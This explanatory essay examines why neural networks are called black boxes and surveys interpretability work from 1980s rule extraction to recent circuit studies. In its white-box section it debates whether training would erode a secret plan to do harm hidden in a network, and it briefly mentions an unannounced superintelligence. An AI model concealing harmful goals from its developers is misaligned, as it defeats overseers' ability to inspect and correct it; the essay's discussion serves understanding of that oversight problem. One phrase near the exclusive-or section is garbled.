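# The "black box" objection to neural networks: what learned weights hide and what has been read from them

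## What people mean when they call a neural network a black box

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large collection of numbers set by a training procedure rather than a programmer. Such networks recognise faces, translate text and produce the answers of chatbots. Engineers call a device a black box when they can observe what goes in and what comes out but nothing in between, and people have applied the phrase to neural networks for decades. It is an odd fit, because anyone who has the file that stores a network can print every number in it, but the file does not explain what the numbers do.

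In *The Myth of Model Interpretability* (2015), an article for KDnuggets, Zachary Lipton, then a doctoral student in computer science, described the popular complaint that people can pass an input into a neural network and observe the output, but cannot reason about what happened in the middle. Lipton's Google search for "neural network black box" returned 2.4 million results, while the same search for logistic regression, an older statistical method, returned 600,000, and most of those pages presented it as the interpretable alternative. In the University of Queensland's *If we don’t control the AI industry* (2025), Michael Noetel described AI systems as "grown, not crafted", with billions to trillions of parameters whose workings remain largely opaque. Some writers also infer that a superintelligence could emerge from such a system unannounced, but that is a separate claim and needs its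 own evidence.

### What the file contains

The basic part of a network is the neuron, or unit. It multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products together with one more number, the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed function f:

a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

The result, a, is the unit's activation. The function has to be nonlinear, because a stack of linear steps is equivalent to a single linear step. A common choice returns the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Units are arranged in layers. Each layer's activations are the next layer's inputs, and the layers between input and output are called hidden layers. The weights and biases, together called the network's parameters, stay fixed once training ends, while activations change with every input. So "looking inside" can refer to two different tasks, reading the parameters or watching the activations as the network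 processes an input.

People choose the number of layers, the number of units in each, the function f and the training data, but training sets the weights, which usually start out random. The training program repeats one step many times. In each step, it runs the network on some examples and computes a loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs were. An algorithm called backpropagation then calculates, for every weight at once, how steeply the loss would rise or fall if that weight increased slightly. These slopes make up the gradient, and gradient descent moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

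Suppose a network has a single weight, w, and outputs w times x. If w starts at 1 and the training example has x = 2 and a right answer of 6, the output is 2, the squared error is 16, and the slope of that error with respect to w is −16. A training step with a step size of 0.05 moves the weight to 1.8, which raises the output to 3.6 and lowers the squared error to 5.76. Training a language model means doing this with billions of weights, and the procedure never attaches a meaning to any of them.

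Most current language models are transformers. A transformer handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents the token at each position as a long list of numbers called the residual stream. Each layer takes the residual stream as input and adds its result back to it. The layers contain two kinds of components, attention and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). Attention moves information between positions. It computes how strongly each token should draw on each earlier one, then copies over a mixture in those proportions. An MLP processes one position at a time with units of the kind described above, which are called "MLP neurons". At the end, the model converts the residual stream at the last position into a probability for every token that could come next. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next,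 so a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6.

### Two networks for exclusive-or

A very small task is enough to show the gap between seeing the numbers and knowing what they compute. Exclusive-or takes two inputs, x and y, each 0 or 1, and should give 1 when exactly one of them is 1. No single unit can do this, so a network needs a hidden layer. Let step(z) be 1 when z is positive and 0 otherwise. (Gradient descent could not train such units, since a step is flat almost everywhere and offers no slope to follow, but they keep the arithmetic easy.) Here is one solution, which I'll-free shorthand can call the sum network:

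h1 = step(x + y − 0.5)
h2 = step(x + y − 1.5)
output = step(h1 − 2·h2 − 0.5)

The other can go by the name of the difference network:

h1 = step(x − y − 0.5)
h2 = step(y − x − 0.5)
output = step(h1 + h2 − 0.5)

| x, y | Sum network: h1, h2 | Output | Difference network: h1, h2 | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
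| 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

Each network's six weights and three biases are visible, but a reader still has to work out what the hidden units do. In the sum network, h1 is 1 when at least one input is 1, and h2 is 1 only when both are. The weight of −2 on h2 makes the output 0 when both inputs are 1, so the output is 1 only when exactly one input is. In the difference network, h1 is 1 only when x is 1 and y is 0, h2 is 1 only when y is 1 and x is 0, and the output is 1 if either hidden unit is.

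Someone who could only submit zeros and ones and read the answers could never tell which network was running. With access to the network's internals, they could find out quickly by holding h2 at 0, an operation researchers call ablation. The sum network then wrongly answers 1 to the input (1, 1), because nothing cancels h1. The difference network still answers (1, 1) correctly but gets (0, 1) wrong.

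The two networks can also disagree when the inputs are fractions. At (0.4, 0.4), the sum network outputs 1 and the difference network outputs 0. The sum network outputs 1 whenever x + y is between 0.5 and 1.5, and the difference network does so whenever x and y are more than 0.5 apart, so for a random point in the unit square they disagree half the time. Both are correct on all four original inputs, so testing them on those inputs doesn't reveal the disagreement.

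Ablation settled the matter here because there were only two candidates. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) instead searched exhaustively for candidates in a network with two hidden layers of three units each, trained on exclusive-or. The search found 85 sub-networks, or circuits, that still computed the function perfectly with everything else deleted. Each circuit's units could be read as logic gates in an average of 536 ways consistent with the activations, giving about 45,500 readings in all, most of them incompatible with one another. Across networks trained on simple logic gates, the median number of readings rose from 38 with two units per hidden layer to 910,000 with five.

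Several explanations can fit the same network partly because the criteria are lenient. A circuit that gives the right answers on its own may still leave out what the deleted parts were doing in the full network, and Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter rules that require an explanation to account for those parts. Training one network on several logic gates at once also reduced the number of explanations. But *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports structurally different, functionally interchangeable circuits in larger models, the Pythia language models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, and *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that several circuits with little overlap can reproduce the same behaviour.

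### Access, comprehension and prediction

A person who calls a neural network a black box may mean that outsiders cannot see inside it, that the inside is visible but nobody can say what it does, or that nobody can tell how the network will behave on new inputs. One of these complaints can be true when another is false, depending on the model and on who is asking.

Developers of open-weight models such as Qwen3, Llama and Gemma publish the parameters. Anyone with suitable hardware can read and change the weights and activations, so the complaint that people can't look inside is wrong, at least for the finished model, though the training data often stays private. A customer who uses a model through a company's paid interface typically gets only text back, perhaps with probabilities for a few tokens, and cannot inspect the weights. This comes close to the extreme case in Emily Sullivan's *Understanding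 from Machine Learning Models* (2022), where people know only a black box's inputs and outputs. The company's own staff have the same access as someone with a copy of an open-weight model.

Even people with access to a network's weights have trouble understanding it. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) shows how a successful intervention can mislead them. Yavuz identified 12 MLP neurons in Qwen3-0.6B, a small open-weight model, that mattered for questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero cut the model's margin in favour of the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons did almost nothing. But replacing the 12 neurons' activations with their values from other capital questions barely changed the answers, because those values were nearly the same whatever the question. The model depended on a roughly constant signal, and the tests found no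 sign that it carried anything specific to Paris, so the effect of zeroing the neurons does not show that they store facts about capitals.

A second experiment tested three other small models on two-step riddles. Copying in the activations of 12 neurons from a simpler question usually changed the answer, for instance from Scar to Simba in a riddle about *The Lion King*. In 17 of the 28 cases where copying all 12 had this effect, Yavuz found two non-overlapping subsets that could each do it alone. Finding one set of neurons that produces an answer therefore doesn't rule out another set that also does.

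Predicting whether a model will work is also different from understanding its weights. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, points out that nobody can guarantee in advance that deep learning methods will work on a new problem. He also describes a model that estimated the risk of death from pneumonia. It assigned a lower risk to patients who also had asthma, presumably because hospitals had treated them more aggressively. If doctors had used the model to decide who needed urgent care, those patients might have lost the treatment that had lowered their risk. Someone who understood every weight in the model could still misjudge it, because the lower risk came from how hospitals treated these patients.

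Understanding a rule does not always let people predict its results in detail. Sullivan discusses Thomas Schelling's simulation of segregation, in which a piece on a checkerboard moves if more than 70% of its neighbours are of the other colour. A child can follow the rule, but nobody knows beforehand where each piece will end up. The complaint that language models are hard to predict applies to both open and paid ones. But people who have the weights can test the same fixed model for as long as they like, whereas a company can change the model behind its interface.

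### What philosophers have made of opacity

Lipton mainly criticized the word "interpretable", which different authors use to mean different things. In Lipton's scheme, transparency concerns how a model works and has several levels. A model is simulatable if a person could step through the whole calculation in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. Algorithmic transparency applies when one can prove things about the training method, such as that it will converge on a unique solution. Lipton separates transparency from post hoc explanation, an account given after the fact, such as a written reason, a similar past case or a picture of what a model has learned. Such an account may be useful without describing the mechanism, and Lipton observes that humans are interpretable only in this sense.

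Under this scheme, neural networks are not always less interpretable than other models, since both exclusive-or networks are simulatable and a decision tree with many thousands of branches is not. Weights that are easy to read can also be misleading. In a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency.

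Anders Søgaard calls a network inference-opaque when experts who inspect it cannot say why, in general, it gives a certain output for a certain input, and training-opaque when they cannot say how its training data led to its parameters. Søgaard tests a suspected cause of opacity by adding it to a transparent model, such as a small decision tree, and seeing whether the model becomes opaque. Size makes the model opaque, since nobody can follow a million nested conditions. Nonlinearity does not (people cope with the thresholds in tax systems), and neither do continuous values or internal variables without an everyday meaning. Training-opacity has another source: training adjusts the weights on small batches of data, and the order of the batches can affect the result, so even a network with two parameters can be training-opaque.

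Søgaard also ventures that no small model is inference-opaque. I think the result of Méloux and colleagues puts some pressure on that.

Anyone can recompute the nine-unit network's answers by hand, but thousands of different algorithms are admissible descriptions of how it computes them. Whether that makes the network a black box depends on whether someone who asks why it gave an answer wants the arithmetic or the one correct description of its method.

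Sullivan argues that the main obstacle to understanding the world through a neural network is "link uncertainty", a shortage of evidence connecting the model to the thing it models, rather than the network's opacity. Sullivan compares three networks that are equally opaque but don't provide equal understanding, so something other than opacity must account for the difference. One classifies photographs of moles as cancerous or healthy. Doctors already know that a mole's appearance bears on cancer, so the network can help explain why a particular mole needs a biopsy. Another, Deep Patient, learned to predict illnesses such as schizophrenia from the records of some 700,000 patients. It partly tracks doctors' earlier decisions to order tests, so it suggests hypotheses about disease without explaining it. The third predicted sexual orientation from dating-site photographs. Its developers took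 its accuracy as support for a theory about prenatal hormones, although it relied in part on grooming and habits of posing.

The comparison makes a good case that outside evidence matters, but it is less convincing as a defence of opacity. In a case like Deep Patient, outside evidence is hard to separate from knowledge of the network's workings, because one way to learn whether the network relies on symptoms or on doctors' habits is to find out what it computes. In *The Importance of Understanding Deep Learning*, Räz and Beisbart (2022) argue against Sullivan that a poor understanding of networks does limit what people can understand with them. Their objection is strongest where understanding means being able to explain a phenomenon.

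### The white-box argument

Nora Belrose's *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023) argues that brains, not artificial neural networks, are the black boxes. Nobody can record most of the activity of a brain's 86 billion neurons or measure the strength of its 100 trillion synapses, so parents and teachers have to shape behaviour from outside, with examples, rewards and punishments. Belrose calls artificial networks white boxes because "we have full read-write access to their internals". Backpropagation can compute how every weight should change to improve any measure of performance that the developers specify. Belrose concludes that gradient descent is almost impossible to trick. If a network contained a secret plan to do harm, the essay argues, the plan would enter into the computation, and training would very probably weaken it, since it would not help performance and gradient descent tends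 towards the simplest solution that performs well. Belrose and Quintin Pope repeated the white-box claim later that year in "AI is easy to control".

Steven Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, accepts the facts about access but denies that access amounts to understanding. He argues that it might take decades of work to find a satisfying, intuitive explanation of why a language model reliably answers "apple" rather than "banana" to some prompt. By contrast, if an aeroplane tends to pitch left in thin air, its designers can probably explain why fairly soon, and the programmers of an operating system can often explain its quirks within minutes. Byrnes would like everyone to drop both "black box" and "white box" and say what they mean. Nate Soares (2023), in *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"*, also saw a "huge gap" between having the weights and understanding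 them, and thought the slow pace of research undercut the hope that access offers.

Pope replied that Soares had missed the point. He said the white-box claim was about optimisation. Methods that use the gradient control a system better than methods that work from outside, even if the person using them does not know how the system works. So the two sides disagreed less about opacity than their vocabulary suggests. Pope's claim does not address, and was not meant to address, the complaint that people do not understand how these networks work.

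The complaint about prediction does apply here. Gradient descent reduces a loss that developers compute on the examples they have. The sum network and the difference network both have zero error on the four standard inputs, so an optimiser with full access to their weights has no basis for choosing between them, though their outputs differ across half the unit square. Belrose's appeal to simplicity is the natural reply, but both networks have the same nine parameters, and someone would still have to show that the simpler solution is the one people want. More varied training examples would separate these two networks, but with a language model it is hard to know which examples are missing.

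According to a 2017 argument that falls between the two camps, a trained network is hard to understand mostly because what it has learned is complicated, and partly because designers seldom try to make it legible. The tax code and badly maintained software are hard to understand for the same reasons. On this view, it is wrong to say that how a network decides is "impossible to find out even in principle", because one can write out its decision as an explicit formula with 20 or 1,000 weighted terms. People reject such an answer because they want an explanation that uses ordinary language, avoids arbitrary-looking decimals, fits in working memory and loses nothing. There may be no explanation of a complicated concept that does all of this.

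This agrees with Søgaard's emphasis on size and explains why access to a network isn't enough to understand it. But it probably understates how much the difficulty depends on the way a network stores what it has learned, for instance when one neuron helps represent several unrelated concepts. Exclusive-or is about as simple as anything a network can learn, with only four rows in its table, yet Méloux and colleagues found about 45,000 ways to interpret the small network they trained on it.

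## NETtalk and the DNA promoter network: extracting learned content, 1986 to 2000

Researchers began trying to interpret trained networks almost as soon as backpropagation made hidden layers practical to train. These early networks were small enough that researchers could print the weights into a hidden unit as a picture and look for a pattern. When that stopped working, they wrote programs to turn the weights into rules, and for about ten years this seemed a promising answer to the black-box objection.

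### Reading hidden units by eye

In *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, Hinton (1986) trained a network on two family trees, one English and one Italian. The trees had the same shape and twelve people each, so every English person had an Italian counterpart. Given a person and a relationship, such as Colin and "aunt", the network had to switch on the output unit of everyone who fitted. It had one input unit for each of the 24 people and one for each of the 12 relationships, so the input did not indicate anyone's age or nationality. The person units fed six hidden units. Only one person unit was on at a time, so the 24 weights into a hidden unit showed how strongly it responded to each person.

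Hinton could read several of these lists. One hidden unit separated the English from the Italians. Another tracked generation, with an intermediate activation for the middle generation, and another tracked the branch of the family. No unit tracked the sex of the person in the question, probably because words like "aunt" already settle the sex of the answer. Most units ignored nationality, so the network represented Italians much like their English counterparts and could apply what it had learned about one family to the other. Hinton trained it on 100 of the 104 facts in the trees, and it got all four remaining facts right in one run and three in another.

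The weights became legible partly because Hinton shrank each one by 0.2% after every update, so that only weights that kept reducing the error stayed large. Without this "weight decay" the network solved the task in 573 passes through the data, but Hinton ran it for 1,500 passes with decay to get the weights in the paper. It also helped that generations and family branches are familiar concepts.

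NETtalk was harder to interpret. Sejnowski and Rosenberg built it to convert spelling into phonemes, the basic sounds of speech (*Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text*, 1987). It took in seven letters at a time and produced a phoneme for the middle one. The standard version had 203 input units, 80 hidden units and 26 output units, with 18,629 weights including thresholds. After 50 passes through 1,024 words of a child's transcribed speech, it got 95% of the phonemes right, and 78% on the next 439 words from the same child. A version with 120 hidden units learned the 1,000 most common words in a dictionary to 98% and scored 77% on the full dictionary of 20,012 words before any further training. In later, unpublished experiments, Sejnowski trained a network with an 11-letter window on 18,000 words, and it got 92% of the phonemes right in 2,000 new words.

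A few hidden units were easy to interpret, such as one that responded only to vowels, but most took part in several regularities at once. Sejnowski and Rosenberg therefore looked at patterns across the whole hidden layer. The training words contained 79 pairings of a letter with a sound, and for each pairing they averaged the activation of every hidden unit, which gave 79 lists of 80 numbers. A clustering program then joined the most similar lists into groups, and the most similar groups into larger ones, until they formed a single tree. The tree's main division separated all the vowels from all the consonants. Within that division, vowels were arranged mostly by letter and consonants more by sound.

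The split between vowels and consonants is not very surprising, because the layer analyzed drove output units that stood for features of articulation, such as vowel height, and vowels and consonants use largely different features. The arrangement inside each group is more informative, because nobody built it in. Sejnowski and Rosenberg repeated the analysis on three networks that had started from different random weights. The trained weights were completely different, and no unit in one network could be matched with a unit in another. Yet the trees were the same apart from details, so what the networks had in common was a property of groups of units.

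They also found that randomly changing every weight by up to 0.5 did little harm, which suggested that each weight needed only about four bits of precision. At that precision the standard network held roughly 80,000 bits, while the dictionary with its pronunciations took up nearly 2,000,000, so the network could not have memorised the dictionary word by word.

Researchers had similar success interpreting networks trained on other tasks. Baron's survey *Knowledge Extraction From Neural Networks* (1994) describes a network that Bochereau and Bourgine trained to make the opening call in bridge. One hidden unit tracked the number of points in a hand, and others each corresponded to one suit. But Baron points out that these interpretations depended on the task, and that researchers had to work out each one afresh.

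Dean Pomerleau's self-driving network at Carnegie Mellon University shows how much someone examining a network could miss. Pomerleau (1988) reported in *ALVINN* that the network's internal representation changed dramatically with its training conditions. A version from around 1990 had 960 input units, 5 hidden units and 30 output units for steering directions, with fewer than 5,000 connections in all. In 1991, according to Scientific American's *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?* (2016), Pomerleau was riding in a Humvee controlled by the network when it swerved as it approached a bridge, and he had to grab the wheel to avoid a crash. He found out why only after extensive tests of how the network responded to different images. It had been using the grass at the roadside to tell which way the road went, and the bridge had no grass.

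Grass is a good guide to the direction of a road, so nothing in the training would have discouraged the network from relying on it. The network's accuracy on ordinary roads could not have revealed the problem. Pomerleau and Touretzky later published a study of what the hidden units responded to, *Analysis of Feature Detectors Learned by a Neural Network Autonomous Driving System* (1993). Although the network had only a handful of hidden units, it took a near-accident to show which question to ask about them.

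### From a DNA network to a page of rules

A more systematic approach used a program to translate the network into statements that a specialist could check. The best-known early example concerns promoters, short stretches of DNA where the enzyme RNA polymerase attaches and starts to copy a gene. Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, used 53 promoters and 53 other sequences, each 57 nucleotides long. Each nucleotide could be A, G, T or C, so the network had four input units for each position, 228 in all.

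They started from rules in the biological literature. A sequence counted as a promoter if it made contact with the enzyme at two places, about 35 and 10 nucleotides before the start of the gene, and had the right "conformation", or twist. Each condition required an exact pattern of letters. Real promoters rarely match such patterns perfectly, so the rules rejected all 106 sequences and were right only about the half that were not promoters.

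Towell and Shavlik turned the rules into a network with an algorithm called KBANN. It created a unit for each rule's conclusion and gave large weights to the connections from that rule's conditions. It also added connections with small weights from other inputs, so that training could use evidence the biologists had left out. Backpropagation then adjusted all the weights. The trained network was a more accurate classifier, but nobody could read its roughly 3,000 connections as rules any more.

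Their method for getting rules back out, MofN, looks for statements of the form "at least M of these N conditions hold". It rests on the idea that a unit often treats many of its inputs as interchangeable. Take a unit with four inputs, each 0 or 1, with weights of 2.1, 1.9, 2.0 and 0.1 and a bias of −3.0. MofN handles it as follows:

1. Cluster the weights. The program keeps joining the two closest groups until no two are within 0.25 of each other. This puts 2.1, 1.9 and 2.0 together and leaves 0.1 alone.
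2. Replace each weight with the average of its group, which gives three weights of 2.0 and one of 0.1.
3. Delete the groups that make no difference. One active input from the large group brings the sum to −1.0, or −0.9 if the fourth input is on too. Two active inputs bring it to 1.0 or 1.1. The fourth input never carries the sum across zero, so it goes.
4. Hold the remaining weights fixed and retrain the biases, since the earlier steps can shift the point at which a unit switches on. In this example nothing needs to change.
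5. Write down the rule. The unit is on when 2.0 times the number of active inputs among the first three is more than 3.0.
6. Simplify it to "at least 2 of the first 3".

The same rule holds for the original weights. The two smallest of the first three add up to 3.9, which is enough to switch the unit on. The largest of the three and the fourth input's weight add up to only 2.2, which is not enough.

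The method makes two approximations, so its rules describe a simplified copy of the network. First, it treats every unit as fully on or fully off, although the S-shaped function in these networks gives values in between. A sum of 1.0 gives an activation of 0.73 and a sum of −1.0 gives 0.27, so the next layer receives 0.73 where the rule has "true". Before retraining the biases, MofN makes the function at least five times steeper, which moves these values to about 0.99 and 0.01. Second, it deletes weights that may matter together. Deleting one weight of 0.1 makes little difference, but forty of them add up to 4.0, enough to turn this unit on without any of the first three inputs. Besides the exact check in step 3, MofN runs a heuristic check that deletes any group whose input no training example needed.

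On promoters, Towell and Shavlik found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between the MofN rules and the network. They tested each method on sequences left out of training, repeating a tenfold split of the data ten times. The MofN rules were significantly more accurate than those from three programs that learned or revised rules without a network: C4.5, which builds decision trees from the data alone; EITHER, which edits the biologists' rules directly; and LINUS, which gives C4.5 those rules' conclusions as additional inputs. On a related task, finding the points where cells cut unneeded stretches out of a gene's copy, MofN, C4.5, LINUS and the network all performed about equally well, so using a network improved accuracy only on promoters. Towell and Shavlik suggest that promoters suit M-of-N rules because the enzyme needs enough of its possible bonds to form, whichever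 ones they are.

The promoter rules fill less than a page. One requires at least three of five particular letters near position −35, where the original rules required a complete match. Others are weighted sums that the paper calls "somewhat murky". The rules also omit conformation, which the network had learned to disregard. Since EITHER dropped it as well and LINUS seldom used it, the omission probably reflects something about promoters that a biologist could test, rather than a quirk of one network.

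Rule-extraction researchers measured how well rules describe a network by their fidelity, the share of examples on which the rules and the network give the same answer, whether or not that answer is correct. On the training examples, the MofN promoter rules had a fidelity of 99%, but on the examples that the network got wrong, they agreed with it only 10% of the time. On the gene-cutting task, fidelity was 93% overall and 31% where the network was wrong. The high averages mostly reflect cases in which both gave the correct answer. The rules usually did not reproduce the network's mistakes, so they were little help in explaining them.

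In some tests, on the gene-cutting task and on artificial problems where Towell and Shavlik knew the correct rule and gave the network a faulty version to start from, the extracted rules did better than their network. In one set of comparisons, MofN's rules reached the correct concept from fewer examples than the network did in all but one condition. The network had fitted the training examples perfectly, but chance correlations among its many small weights led to errors on new examples, and MofN had discarded those weights. Discarding them helps if the aim is a good classifier, but it means the extracted rules left out part of what the network was doing.

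The artificial problems also show the approach's limits. One concept was "exactly two of these six features are present", which takes 15 ordinary if-then rules with six conditions each but only one rule with two M-of-N clauses. The network failed to learn even its training examples for 7 of the 15 faulty starting theories. When MofN did arrive at this concept, it recovered the correct rule exactly. The method also needs a network that people could read before training, because the names in its output ("minus 35", "contact") come from the rules that went in. It assumes that training has not changed what the named units stand for. Towell and Shavlik found that the meanings were usually stable, but they list large shifts among the method's limitations.

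### Opening the network or only querying it

MofN works unit by unit from the weights, while another family of methods uses only the network's answers. Andrews, Diederich and Tickle's *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (1995) gave the field its vocabulary for these approaches. It called methods that work from individual units "decompositional", methods that only query the network "pedagogical", and mixtures of the two "eclectic". It also set out what a good extraction method should achieve. The rules should be accurate on new examples, faithful to the network's answers, and comprehensible, which in practice meant few rules with few conditions each. They should be consistent, so that networks from separate training runs yield rules that classify new examples the same way. The survey also considered how expressive the rule language is, how much computation the extraction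 takes, and whether a method works on ordinary networks or only on specially trained ones.

These criteria conflict. MofN did well on accuracy and length but needed a special network. Towell and Shavlik compared MofN with SUBSET, their version of what was then the standard approach. SUBSET lists combinations of inputs that are sufficient to switch a unit on. For the four-input unit above, it would return three rules, one for each pair of the first three inputs. On promoters it produced 322 rules with a total of 1,582 conditions, and they were less accurate than MofN's rules, of which there were about nine.

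In 1996 Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-structured Representations of Trained Networks*, introduced TREPAN, the best-known method of the querying kind. TREPAN builds a decision tree that imitates a network. It begins by discarding the true labels of the training examples and replacing them with the network's answers. The tree starts as a single node, and TREPAN repeatedly chooses a node to expand by giving each one a score:

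score = (share of inputs that reach the node) × (1 − fidelity at the node)

A node that receives 40% of inputs and matches the network on 90% of them scores 0.04. A node that receives 10% of inputs and matches the network on half of them scores 0.05, so TREPAN would expand the second node first.

TREPAN splits each node using examples that reach it. Ordinary tree-building programs run short of these as the tree grows, because each split divides the same data further. TREPAN generates more by creating inputs that satisfy every test on the path to the node, drawing each feature's value from the range seen in the training data. It then uses the network to classify them. In the experiments, it used at least 1,000 examples, real or generated, for every split. It picks the single test that best separates the network's classifications, then tries to improve it by adding conditions one at a time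 to form an M-of-N test. TREPAN stops splitting a node when it estimates with enough confidence that nearly all inputs reaching that node get the same classification, and it limits the whole tree to 15 internal nodes.

Craven and Shavlik tried TREPAN on four tasks, using test examples that the networks had not seen:

| Task | Network accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN's fidelity to the network |
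| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 71.0% | 94.1% |
| Promoters (a larger set of 468) | 90.6% | 87.6% | 84.4% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 91.4% | 90.3% | 92.4% |
| Votes in Congress | 92.2% | 90.8% | 89.2% | 95.9% |

TREPAN's trees were more accurate than those C4.5 learned directly from the data, though on promoters the difference was not statistically significant. They were also compact, with an average of 10 internal nodes for protein-coding DNA, compared with 155 for C4.5. A network can evidently be useful for training a decision tree, since it can label as many invented examples as the tree needs.

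The fidelity figures need a baseline, however, because two classifiers that are both usually right will usually agree, even if they have nothing else in common. On promoters, a network that is right 90.6% of the time and a tree that is right 87.6% of the time would agree on about 81% of examples if their errors were unrelated, and the observed agreement was only slightly higher, at 85.7%. On heart disease, the observed agreement was 94.1%, well above the 72% given by the same calculation, so the tree did capture much of what was peculiar to the network. Papers of the period generally reported fidelity without this comparison, which made weak imitations look stronger.

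TREPAN's inventors were proud that it used the network only "as a black box to answer queries". It works with any architecture and would work equally well on a system that is not a neural network. But this generality has a drawback, which the two exclusive-or networks from the previous section illustrate. A method that only queries them with zeros and ones has to describe both in the same way, with 100% fidelity to each. A method that works unit by unit would describe them differently, because their hidden units detect different things. Only the unit-by-unit descriptions match how the networks reach their answers. Researchers now call this property mechanistic faithfulness, and unlike fidelity, it cannot be measured from outputs alone.

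Decompositional methods are not automatically faithful in this sense. MofN averages the weights, deletes some of them and retrains the biases. Towell and Shavlik judged the extracted rules by the answers they gave, and did not check whether each rule's truth value tracked the activation of the unit it was supposed to describe.

### Proofs and automata

Fidelity on a sample also doesn't show whether the rules match the network on other inputs, so a few researchers wanted rules that provably hold for every input. *Using Neural Networks for Data Mining*, an overview by Craven and Shavlik, gives an example of such a proof. The network has a single output unit and five yes-or-no inputs with weights of 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4 and a bias of −9. The proposed rule is that the unit is on whenever x₁ and x₂ are true and x₅ is false. Under those conditions the sum is 6 + 4 − 9 = 1, plus between 0 and 4 from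 the other two inputs. It is therefore always positive, and the rule always holds. All three conditions are necessary. Without the one on x₅, for example, the sum could fall to −3.

Stephen Gallant extended this reasoning to networks with hidden layers by giving each unit a range of possible activations and passing these ranges forward layer by layer. Sebastian Thrun's validity interval analysis, from the mid-1990s, also passed them backwards. To prove a rule, one assumes that its conditions hold but the network gives an answer that contradicts it. Linear programming then narrows each unit's range to values compatible with those of the units connected to it. If any range becomes empty, the rule is proved, because no input can break it.

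If no range becomes empty, the rule may still be true. The method keeps a separate range for each unit, so it doesn't capture how units vary together. In the sum network, h2 can never be on while h1 is off, because h2 turns on only when both inputs are 1, and h1 turns on when at least one is. Two separate ranges, each running from 0 to 1, would still allow that combination. The looser the ranges become over successive layers, the more true rules the program fails to prove. The method also only checks rules, and Craven and Shavlik observed that Thrun had no search method that could find a concise set of rules worth checking.

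Recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time and feed their hidden activations back in at each step as a memory, required a different kind of description. C. Lee Giles, Christian Omlin and their colleagues trained such networks to tell whether strings of zeros and ones belonged to a simple formal language. Baron describes the aim as finding a deterministic finite automaton, a machine with a fixed list of states and a rule for moving between them, that accepts and rejects the same strings as the network. Four states are enough for the language of strings without three zeros in a row. Three states record whether the string so far ends in no zeros, one or two, and the fourth records that three zeros in a row have already occurred.

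To extract the automaton, Giles's group divided the range of each hidden unit into equal parts. Three units with two parts each, for example, divide the space of possible activations into eight boxes. Starting from the box that contains the network's initial state, the program feeds in a 0 and a 1 and records which box each leads to, then does the same from every new box it reaches. The boxes become the automaton's states, and a standard algorithm merges any that behave identically. When the network had learned well, the resulting automaton was often the smallest one possible for the language.

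The extracted automaton still described an idealised network. Two activation patterns in the same box can lead to different boxes at the next step, and the automaton then no longer matches the network. Smaller boxes reduce the problem, but dividing the range of each of ten units into ten parts makes ten billion boxes. Omlin and Giles found that different divisions gave different automata for the same network, all consistent with the training strings, and offered a heuristic for choosing among them. Some of the extracted automata also classified long strings more accurately than the networks did, because a network's activations can drift over a long string and an automaton's states can't. As with MofN, the simplified description classified better because it left out some of the network's actual behaviour.

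### Why rule extraction stalled

The most obvious obstacle was the number of possible rules. Craven and Shavlik count 3ⁿ candidates for n yes-or-no inputs, because a rule can require each input to be true, require it to be false or leave it out. That makes 243 candidates for five inputs and a 109-digit number for the promoter network's 228. Researchers therefore restricted the search. Saito and Nakano, for instance, allowed at most four conditions per rule in a network for medical diagnosis, but still got more than 400 rules for one of its 23 outputs, according to Towell and Shavlik.

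Better search alone could not have solved this, because the shortest correct list of ordinary rules is sometimes enormous. A unit that switches on when at least 11 of its 20 inputs are active needs 167,960 rules, one for each set of 11 inputs, and none can be shortened or merged. A single M-of-N rule can replace them all, but such rules only help with units whose weights cluster around a few values.

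In 1996 Mostefa Golea proved that finding the smallest set of if-then rules equivalent to a trained network is computationally hard in the worst case, and that finding the best rule of a given form can be hard even for a single unit. The difficulty can be seen in a network built from a list of requirements such as "x or y or not z". The network has one hidden unit for each requirement, which switches on when the requirement is met, and an output unit that switches on only when every hidden unit is on. Finding out whether this network ever answers yes means deciding whether all the requirements can be met together. This is the satisfiability problem, for which no known method is fast in every case. So even a description as simple as "it always answers no" can be very hard to verify. These worst-case results rule out an extraction method that is guaranteed to work quickly on any network. They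 do not show that the networks people actually train are hard to describe, and the promoter network was not.

Rule extraction also depended on inputs that are meaningful individually. A biologist can use "a T at position −36", and a doctor can use "chest pain". A single pixel of a photograph means nothing by itself, so even a correct rule about 300 pixels would be useless. The method suited tables of named features, but neural networks later had their greatest successes with images, sound and text. In those networks, meaningful features have to be found in the hidden layers, where most units do not stand for one thing, as Sejnowski and Rosenberg had found in NETtalk.

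The harm from lacking a test for mechanistic faithfulness was harder to see. A bank that needs a readable scoring rule may accept a tree that agrees with its network 95% of the time. An engineer in Pomerleau's position would not, because the important cases are those where a plausible description and the network disagree. On roads with grassy edges, a tree that referred only to the road could have scored very well on the field's measures, even if the network relied on the grass.

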